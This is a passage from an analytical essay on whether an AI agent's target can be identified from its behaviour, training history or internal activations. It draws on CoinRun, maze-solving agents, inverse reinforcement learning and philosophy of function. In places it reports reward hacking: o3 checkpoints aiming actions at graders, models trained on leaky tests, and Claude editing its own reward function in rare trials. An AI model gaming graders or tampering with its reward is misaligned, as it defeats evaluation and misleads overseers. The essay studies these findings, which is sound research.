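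Tugby explains that philosophers who want to define goals by behaviour can't solve this problem by appealing to the cat's intentions, because an intention is itself directed at a goal. The obvious alternative is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. We can only guess the answer for a cat in the past, but Langosco and colleagues could test their agent by moving the coin and watching what the agent did.

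### What happens to an observer who picks the coin?

An observer who insists that the CoinRun agent's target is the coin should expect the agent to turn back for a coin it has missed, but it doesn't. The observer chose to ask about the coin, but the agent's behaviour showed that the coin wasn't its target.

It is therefore true that nothing in an agent's behaviour specifies its target (step 2), but this is easy to overstate, because the behaviour still rules some targets out. The late o3 checkpoint's choices about its promise likewise ruled out pleasing OpenAI's leadership as its target.

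Flint similarly argues that physical optimizing systems are "discovered" and not designed. The possible arrangements of the world contain countless basins, and a system that enters one will move towards the bottom whether or not anybody has noticed the basin. A commenter on Flint's essay argued that a liver optimises various bodily tasks, but not its owner's income. A healthy liver may help someone earn a living, but if their employer cut their pay, the liver would do nothing to restore it, regardless of what an observer cared about.

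Garson gives a similar answer to critics who say that someone must arbitrarily stipulate a system's goal. The muscles and kidneys add or remove water to keep the blood at about 90% water. Anyone who understands the definition of a goal and some basic physiology can work out that this level is a goal of the system.

Bedau raises three objections to the view that a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in its goal. If that were true, goal-directed systems could not exist without humans. Undiscovered species would have no goals, because nobody cares about them, and a marble would have a goal if someone cared whether it returned to the bottom of a bowl. These objections are effective against that view but weaker against Abel and colleagues, who could choose a frame today and apply it to a fish that lived long before there were people.

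### What the observer still chooses

A relativist can accept that the coin is the wrong answer and still point out that the observer made choices before the agent moved, such as which targets to consider. Another commenter on Flint's essay argued that much depends on whether the target set "feels like it forms a natural class to the observer", which in turn depends on what that observer has seen before.

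The verdict also depends on how the observer describes the system. Another commenter pointed out that an observer could add any number of dummy variables that the system always resets to zero. This would make the set of starting states as large as the observer liked without enlarging the target set. By Flint's definition, the system would then look like an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, even though its useful behaviour had not changed. Observers therefore need to limit which descriptions count, just as they need to filter out trivial targets.

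The worry about natural classes is practical, because few people listing targets would have thought of the green grid that some agents relied on. But an observer can miss the best description only if some descriptions are better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the relativist view that observers choose an agent's goal.

In *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the control theorist Powers (1978) offered a way to narrow the list of possible targets without relying on the observer's tastes. Powers wrote that natural systems' behaviour is "not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". A natural control system can be organised only around effects on its own inputs, because it has no other access to the consequences of its actions. If the same holds for trained agents, an observer should look for targets in what the agent receives, such as the red, green and blue grids, before considering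 categories that people find natural.

Rajcic and Søgaard would object that a goal can lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut may be on the way to Venus while thinking of it as the Evening Star. But the Evening Star is Venus, so an astronaut who reaches one has reached the other, whereas a mouse that finds something yellow may have found a sponge instead of cheese.

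The observer also chooses the perturbations, and that choice can reverse the verdict. The CoinRun agent passes the test for pursuing the coin as long as nobody moves the coin, and whether Claude Opus 4.7 looks like a reliable hacker depends on how many examples of hacking it has seen.

The verdict also depends on the standard of prediction. Whether Orseau and colleagues' triangle counted as an agent depended on whether the observer allowed its goal to change. Someone must also decide what success rate is high enough before anyone can say whether the maze-solving mouse passes the test for the cheese.

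But all these choices can be made part of the question. "Is the agent directed at the coin?" is better asked as "When the coin can be anywhere in the level, does the agent score higher if it can see the coin than if it can't?" Shah and colleagues found hardly any difference, and an observer with other interests would have got the same scores from the same test on the same agents. Two observers who use different perturbations can both be right because they are asking different questions. The verdict is therefore relative to a target, a range of perturbations and a standard of success, but not to the observer.

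A relativist might reply that a long list of test results, however accurate, leaves out the agent's goal. People who are worried about an AI agent want to know what it is after, and they can't learn from the list which tests matter. The objection is fair, because someone does have to decide which situations are important. A company that plans to use an agent in one place may reasonably choose different tests from a regulator concerned with many places.

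But the observer's purpose limits the choice. If a company wants to know what the agent will do when coins are scattered around the level, testing it only with the coin beside the wall is a mistake, whatever the company would like to believe. Two people with the same purpose can disagree about which tests to run, and one of them can be wrong.

The observer doesn't have to choose one target in advance either, though step 3 might suggest otherwise. Brown and Young chose the 24 objects in their mazes, but the agents' behaviour determined which one ranked first. The claim that a verdict needs a named target (step 1) is true only for some measures, since Xu and Rivera's score doesn't require one.

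The relativist's best remaining case is an agent with several targets that fit its behavior equally well. In levels that run from left to right, an observer can describe the CoinRun agent's target as either "reach the end of the level" or "move right". But the two descriptions predict different movements in a mirrored level, and what the agent did there would not depend on which one the observer preferred. The evidence so far doesn't settle which target is correct. Two observers who choose differently are making incompatible guesses about a level nobody has tried, so they can't both be right.

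An observer is entirely free to choose between targets only if no possible change could distinguish them. For example, a mouse's goal could be described as "get the cheese" or as "get the cheese, and seven is a prime number." The second goal adds a condition, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's general version of the problem, but this condition can never fail. The observer can therefore attribute either goal to the mouse without changing any prediction about what it will do.

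## Can more tests, training history or the agent's internals single out one target?

A new test, such as a mirrored CoinRun level, can distinguish between some targets that fit an agent's past behaviour equally well, but no test can distinguish between others. Amin and Singh (2016) formalise this difference in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, an observer assumes that an agent behaves optimally and tries to work out which reward function it is maximising. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the agent's behaviour in any one environment.

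Some of these reward functions express the same preferences in different numbers. If four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to an agent, it will behave exactly as if they were worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent should do. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They also use the term for the reward function that gives zero for everything, which fits any behaviour.

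Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observer has seen too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or another square on the way, *y*, may be rewarding too. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze the agent shows that it values *y*, and in another it chooses *y* over *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four.

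An observer who could build any environment at all would need surprisingly few of them. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the places and let the agent choose, in each pair, which of the two to stay in. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best place. Do the same to find the worst.
2. In every other place, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble, with probability *α* of going to the worst place and 1 − *α* of going to the best. If the agent is indifferent, the place is worth 1 − *α* on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Home in on that *α* by halving the range each time.

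One experiment can test many places at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. For 100 places and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

### The ties left in CoinRun

The tie between "reach the end of the level" and "move right" is experimental, but the tie between "move right" and "increase horizontal position" seems to be representational. If an agent gains a point for each step to the right and loses a point for each step to the left, its total is its final position minus its starting position. An agent that maximises this total will therefore behave the same as one that maximises its final position, in both ordinary and mirrored levels.

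But this depends on what "move right" means. If it means pressing the button for right, a conveyor belt running to the left could distinguish the two goals. An agent that wants to press the button would stay on the belt and keep pressing, even while the belt carried it backwards, whereas one that wants to get further right would try to jump off. Observers who disagree about two descriptions should first try to think of a level where the descriptions predict different behavior.

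Amin and Singh's result also requires the agent to behave perfectly in every environment the observer builds, which trained agents don't do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists perfect behaviour among several conditions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

If the agent can make mistakes, even unlimited testing may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*:

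*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer sees only the agent's policy, *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy if paired with the right planner, because there is always a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. This holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Three different descriptions of the CoinRun agent predict the same movements. Its goal might be to reach the end of the level, and it plans well. Its goal might be to avoid the end, but it plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Or its goal might be to get the coin, but its planner sends it to the right wherever the coin is.

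Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't single out the first description. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning "wants the end, plans well" into "hates the end, plans perfectly badly" takes only two minus signs, so the second is about as simple as the first. Descriptions in which the planner or the reward function alone specifies the agent's behavior are even simpler. For example, the agent may want nothing and have a planner that just produces *π*. Adding a desire for the coin to that description makes it only slightly longer.

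This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which any chosen description is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue only about "reasonable" languages, which have no settled definition.

They conclude that an observer has to assume something about the agent's goals or mistakes that can't be inferred from its behaviour. People do this all the time. When a friend walks into a glass door, we assume they wanted to get outside and didn't see the glass, and nearly everyone would agree.

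A relativist about goals can fairly cite this result as support, but it matters less to anyone who only wants to know what an agent will do, since the rival descriptions all predict the same behavior. The choice between them matters if something might correct the agent's mistakes. For example, an agent that had wanted the coin all along might start turning back for it if it had better vision or more training. The descriptions also differ about how the agent gets from its goal to its actions, which researchers can investigate by looking inside it.

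### Would the agent adapt?

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent's "true" goal should keep predicting its behaviour when conditions change. By this standard, the coin was not the CoinRun agent's true goal. The proposal still needs a limit on what can count as a goal, because the goal "behave exactly as it does" would predict the behaviour of any object, even a brick, under any change.

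MacDermott and colleagues took the idea from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), who define agents in *Discovering Agents* as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will switch to going left. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe well, but it isn't an agent, because it would not grow if someone fitted a wider pipe.

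The mouse must learn of the change before it settles on a policy. Most trained agents can't do this, because their networks stop learning when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a finished policy is generally not an agent, although the policy and its training process together are. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

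On this definition, the coin in CoinRun is plausibly the target of the training process but probably not of the agent it produced. The training process adapts to where the coin is, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved it in 2% of training levels, but the finished policy doesn't.

This distinction is harder to draw for language models, because a model can adapt to a change described in its prompt without new training. Højmark and colleagues ran roughly this sort of test when they changed what a model believed its grader would reward and checked whether its choices changed accordingly.

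### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an AI's decisions outside its training environment. They assume that the AI maximises a known quantity and is right about the effects of all its decisions in training.

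In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure at a level that two in five ordinary patients have. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two world models the AI might have learned.

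| Patients | Model the AI has learned | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

Both models match everything that happens to ordinary patients, so the AI chooses B for them under either one. With the second drug, it would choose B under the first model and A under the second. Its earlier behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

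Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision under a new condition. Roughly, that condition must have been common enough in training. Otherwise, there are always two models that fit the same behaviour but imply different decisions.

A surprising action in a new environment is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal, because an unexpected belief might have caused it. The medical AI has the same goal under both models. A single new test would show which treatment it chooses for the new patients, but the next unfamiliar condition would raise the same uncertainty.

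### What training rewarded

Many philosophers would look for the agent's target in its past. On their view, a thing's function is whatever it was selected for, so a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that some of these theories count learning as a form of selection, alongside evolution. On David Papineau's account, a desire is for food if selection favoured it because it led to food.

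CoinRun's training strengthened whatever behaviour led to the coin, since nothing else earned a reward. If this selection determines the agent's goal, its target is the coin, and running past the coin is a malfunction. No observer has to choose the target. On this view, a system can also have a goal it never reaches, which is hard to account for if the only evidence is what the system reaches.

But selection may favour several things at once. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small dark object moves quickly across its view. In a frog's usual surroundings these objects are often flies, but an airgun pellet might set off the same response. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks whether the signal in the frog's brain represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. The frog's ancestors survived because detecting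 small dark moving things helped them catch flies, which gave them food, so all three are part of the explanation. The same candidates arise if we ask instead what the frog is trying to catch.

Ruth Millikan works out what the frog's signal is about by looking at what uses it. The signal's function is to guide the tongue, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something that fed them, so she concludes that the signal is about food. Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the signal. She argues that because the frog's eyes and brain can't detect whether something is nutritious, selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutrition. In her view, the signal is about small dark moving things, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented anything.

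Each answer is hard to keep fixed on one target. Neander points out that a male hoverfly chases females, but only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs helped his ancestors to reproduce. Millikan's approach seems to imply that he has made a mistake if he chases one that a bat is about to eat. Neander's own approach risks the opposite error of treating patterns of light on the frog's retina as the target, because the frog responds to small dark things only by responding to those patterns. Neander replies that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Bergman reports that many philosophers think this reply fails.

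The CoinRun agent has a similar chain of candidates. It moves right to reach the end, reaches the end to touch the coin, and touches the coin to get the reward. Given the same training history, Millikan's approach favours the coin, or perhaps the reward, while Neander's answer depends on what the network can detect. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the network doesn't represent the coin, training can't have favoured it for responding to coins, and Neander's target is more likely to be the wall or the ledges nearby.

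The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument that selection can't separate two features that always occur together, because any behaviour that is useful around one is equally useful around the other. Someone could reply that the reward in CoinRun depended on the coin and not on the wall, because removing the coin would also have removed the reward.

This reply does identify the coin. But if the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the place where the coin lay, using the same levels and random seed, every reward would have arrived at the same moment and training would have produced an identical network. A selection theorist would have to say that the first agent is after the coin and the second is after a place. Most supporters of these theories accept that two physically identical creatures can have thoughts about different things, so this isn't a contradiction. Still,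 both agents would run past a coin in the middle of a level, so anyone who relied on the training history to predict the first agent's behaviour would get it wrong.

Training history matches behaviour more closely for reward hackers. Hu and colleagues rewarded their models for passing a leaky test run and never for passing the strict one, so training did not select for doing the task as intended. The target could still be any step in the chain from ending the test run early, to passing it, to receiving the reward.

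Bergman thinks that the frog's signal has no single content, somewhat as "tall" has no exact cut-off. Part of the argument is that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give, and the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. That inference seems hasty, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defends a solution that keeps the link between content and selection.

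### Moving the cheese inside the network

Training affects an agent's behavior only through the network it produces, so researchers can also look for the target in that network. In a maze-solving network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the location of the cheese, and they used these channels to steer the agent.

Mini and colleagues studied a point about halfway through the agent's network, where it represents the maze as 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids. They picked one grid that tracked the cheese and set a single number in it to 5.5, at the position matching some other part of the maze. The agent often went to that part and ignored the real cheese, even though they hadn't retrained it or changed the maze.

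The edits gave only partial control. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues measured how strongly the agent favoured each step of the direct path to a chosen square, with 1 meaning it was certain to take that step. Across small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find.

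This is the kind of evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. If the agent had a planner that ignored the cheese, editing the network's record of where the cheese was would not have changed the agent's route. The edits show that this record helps cause the route, but not whether the channels represent cheese specifically or, for example, anything of the same colour, which is the frog problem again. Researchers could test that by putting other objects in the maze and watching the same channels.

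A similar edit might help researchers choose between "reach the end" and "move right" in CoinRun. If part of the network tracked the end of the level, and editing that signal changed where the agent went, "reach the end" would be better supported than "move right". If researchers searched thoroughly and found no such signal, "move right" would look more likely.

### Reading a language model's map

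*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also looked for goals inside a much larger network, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved towards a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no obstacles to a full maze. For each combination of size and obstacle density, the researchers made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

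The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring one direction. In grids with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

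They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located walls imprecisely, but its predicted position for the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes' maps of the grid were less accurate, but its next move was easier to predict. A probe predicted that move correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning and 41.5% before it, compared with 25% for guessing.

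The researchers also found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves made sense on the map they had decoded. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. Some of that overlap may be chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The real grid also accounted for slightly more of the model's moves than the decoded map did, about 87%.

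It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. When the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, its choices changed only if they replaced activity in every layer at once. Replacing activity in a single layer at the text positions where they had tested the probes had no effect. Mini and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect, because they could often redirect their agent by changing one number.

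The probes also relied on a goal that the researchers had already specified. The prompt specified which square the model should reach, and the researchers trained the probes to find the square they had labelled "goal". A probe can show that the model represents where that square is, but this doesn't establish that the model is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues hope to use the network's internal activity to build more of the candidate targets that MEG tests.

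### Can anyone read a goal from the weights?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there are goals to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups were spread out differently in each task. They then tested whether another classifier could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither a simple classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance.

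They think this is because a network can achieve the same goal in many ways, so no pattern in the weights distinguishes one goal from another. They say the classifier may have been the wrong type, but think this is less likely because both types failed.

The result has limited bearing on agents' goals. These networks sort points and never act, so they can't keep pursuing an outcome when something gets in their way. The classifier failed to identify the task a network had learned, and a task is not obviously a goal. The weights must also contain, in some form, the information the classifier failed to extract, because they determine how a network sorts every point. Testing a network on examples of both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

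Searching raw weights for a goal is also harder than what Mini and colleagues did. They moved the cheese while the network was solving mazes and saw which activations changed with it. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier had only the weights, with no behaviour to compare them with. Their point that one goal can be achieved in many ways still matters, because researchers who find the cheese channels in one network may have to start the search again in the next.

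## Could the agent have no single target?

A search for an agent's target could also fail because the agent has no single target. The agent might follow a rule, such as going right and jumping over obstacles, that explains its behaviour without any goal. It might switch between several targets as its surroundings change. Or its parts might have different targets, as the actor and the critic do in the CoinRun network. Each possibility predicts different behaviour, so an observer can test them separately.

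### A rule that needs no goal

The CoinRun agent is simple enough that a plain rule could plausibly explain its behavior. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which choose each action from the current picture and keep no memory of earlier ones. Such an agent can't form a plan at the start of a level and then carry it out. If "go right, and jump when something is in the way" predicts every button it presses, we don't need to add that it has the goal of reaching the end.

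Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained in too little variety tend to memorise a sequence of actions, which fails when the surroundings change. The CoinRun agent hasn't done that, because it avoids obstacles in levels it has never seen. But this doesn't show that it has a goal, since a fixed rule like "jump when something is in the way" would also work on new levels by responding to obstacles wherever they are.

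CoinRun may be too easy to show whether an agent is following a rule like this or pursuing a goal. Armstrong and colleagues' random program, which ignored the screen, got the coin nearly as often as their trained agent. A better test would be a level whose only route to the end begins with a climb to the left. An agent following the rule would stay pressed against the barrier on its right, while one heading for the end would turn back, if it had the skill. One successful detour wouldn't be enough to show that the agent had a goal, since Portia spiders make detours by following a simple rule. Success at many different kinds of detour would be stronger evidence, because the rule would need another clause for each kind.

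The maze experiments are harder to explain by a simple rule. Langosco and colleagues generated their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. The route to the upper right corner may start by going down or left, so an agent that simply moved up and right whenever it could would soon get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent reached the corner in new mazes.

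Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked whether their agents were pursuing the wrong target or had stopped behaving competently, since either would lower the score. They measured how well each agent did at the proxy, which they had never used in training. The results suggested that the agents still had enough skill to pursue it. This is evidence that the agents were not following a rule that had broken down, but they could still have been following one that happens to lead to the proxy.

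### Earning reward without aiming at it

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with rewards need not want reward. Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, so you become more likely to go out for pizza again without necessarily caring more about reward. Similarly, an AI rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may get better at noticing rubbish and picking it up, and can then earn reward reliably without representing reward at all.

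Someone might object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the object that gives reward is the only red one in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

This argument rules out one candidate target and leaves many others. The AI that has learned to put rubbish away may still do so whatever is in its path, and would then pass the perturbation test for having a tidy room as its target. Turner expects trained agents to steer towards outcomes like this. A commenter on the essay came closer to the no-target view, agreeing that policies learned by reinforcement learning "are probably not purely described as optimizing anything", but doubted Turner's account of how they deviate.

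The argument covers the kind of training Langosco and colleagues used, but language models are a harder case. Their pretraining text includes discussions of reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. He still distinguishes an AI that tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

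In the 2022 essay, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The late o3 checkpoint made something like this choice. After learning that its grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though that left the task unfinished. But this was one kind of choice in one coding scenario, which doesn't show that it would choose the same way elsewhere.

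### Targets that depend on the situation

Højmark and colleagues allow for an agent with no single target by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. A model might rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and reasoned openly about graders in 30–32%. "Satisfy the grader" describes a large share of what they did, but not all of it. A model with only that target would have nothing to aim at in a situation without a grader.

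A commenter on Turner's later essay similarly says that o3 really does "want" to solve the task and will try strange new methods that training never rewarded, but only in certain kinds of coding work. If so, the same model could be strongly goal-directed in one setting and have a different target, or none, in another.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found mixed targets in a much simpler environment. Researchers can sometimes tell an agent which goal to pursue by including the goal in its input, which is called explicit conditioning, but in this environment they could specify only some of the goals this way. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act like an unintended instruction, and they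 tried to identify which features favoured which goal.

This small study was presented at the 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which limited accepted reports to four pages. Its result fits what Mini and colleagues saw in the mouse that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. But an inexplicable choice is a problem for the idea that each target takes over in its own circumstances, because if nobody can say what those circumstances are, the agent could just as well be choosing at random.

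To support the idea, an observer would have to find a feature that seems to decide the agent's choice, change only that feature in new levels, and see the choice change. Testing many agents on the same levels would also help, because it can show whether a choice depends on the level or on the particular agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this by training 100 agents with different random seeds and testing each on the same 1,000 levels.

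For a language model, the prompt is an obvious feature to change. Paul Christiano relied on this when he objected, in the comments on Soares's post, to the link Soares draws between long tasks and wanting. He argued that a system may be good at working out which action would lead to an outcome without wanting that outcome. If the prompt asks about a different outcome, the system may work just as hard on that one. Its persistence during one long task is then weak evidence that it has a target that lasts beyond the request.

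Another commenter imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The AI might finish the project while aiming only for a good rating on the next hour. Soares had argued elsewhere that the world is too complicated to plan such a project completely in advance, so something has to keep reasoning along the way. That seems right, but a system could do this reasoning one step at a time, without a target that spans the whole project.

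Christiano thinks that a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. On this view, behavior across many kinds of tasks is better evidence of a target than behavior on one long task, so an observer should vary the prompt and look for what the model keeps pursuing. The language model that picked up useless keys in grid worlds, when it was prompted only to reach the goal square, may be a small example.

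### When the actor and the critic disagree

In the CoinRun network, Langosco and colleagues classify the actor's proxy as a direction (moving right) and the critic's as a location (the wall at the end). If we count both as goals, the network has two goals and no single target.

But the critic only predicts reward, and it can predict wrongly without having a rival goal, just as a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. The critic also plays no part in choosing actions once training has ended. As *Two notions of a goal* explains, a trained agent only selects actions, whereas people keep learning from feedback while they act.

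The disagreement would matter if the CoinRun agent kept learning. In a simplified version of its training, an action becomes more likely if this quantity is positive and less likely if it is negative:

reward + critic's estimate afterwards − critic's estimate before

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critic's estimate is 8 just before the permeable wall and 3 just beyond it. Walking through earns no reward, so the result is 0 + 3 − 8 = −5, and training would make the agent less likely to walk through again. For a while, the critic's mistake would make the actor more likely to stay at the wall. But the critic would be learning too, and its estimate there should fall as the expected reward failed to arrive.

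Two parts with different targets therefore divide an agent's behaviour only if both parts influence it. A researcher could test for that influence by changing one part's output and watching whether the agent acts differently. Changing only the critic's final estimate would not affect what the trained CoinRun agent does. The same change could greatly alter the play of a program that uses such estimates to choose its moves, so a conflict between that program's parts would be better evidence that it had no single target.

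### Is a mixture one complicated target?

Someone who believes in a single target can always try to combine the parts of a mixture. A person who wants both money and free time doesn't lack a goal, and we could describe them as wanting the best balance of the two. The mouse might likewise be weighing cheese against the corner. Let the cheese be worth *a* and the corner *b*, and let each step cost *c*. If the cheese is *x* steps away and the corner *y* steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when:

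*x* − *y* < (*a* − *b*) / *c*

This description predicts that the mouse will make the same choice in any two mazes with the same difference in steps, even if a wall separates it from nearby cheese in one of them. Mini and colleagues' results count against this prediction, because the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. An observer could add a bonus for cheese that is close in a straight line. The new description would fit the old mazes better, but the observer would need to test it on new mazes to see whether it also predicts the mouse's choices there.

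The single target of opening chests did not correctly predict behavior in the game with keys and chests. An agent with only that target should have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept collecting them, even though the delay lowers its return if later rewards count for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had difficulty defining the proxy target for their version of the game, so they counted the keys an agent carried. No more than three chests were within reach in the levels that distinguished the targets, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving keys too much weight.

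It is much easier to find a target that fits what an agent has already done. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as every reward function that makes the agent's action the best one in each situation it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. It can also include a complicated target built from the agent's record. A target in the set is only shown to fit the agent's past behavior, and in any situation that training left out, different targets in the set can make different actions best.

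An observer can test a combined target by checking whether the agent's choices are consistent. If an agent prefers a cross to a circle and a circle to a square, a fixed ranking implies that it prefers the cross to the square. Brown and Young's rankings passed a demanding version of this test, because they usually predicted the agents' preferences in pairs that the rankings weren't based on. A single ranking can therefore help predict choices that nobody has yet seen those agents make. If their preferences had often formed cycles, several targets that switch with the surroundings would have described them better. An observer could still have kept the single target by giving it a separate entry for each pair of objects, but those entries wouldn't have predicted any preferences about a new object.
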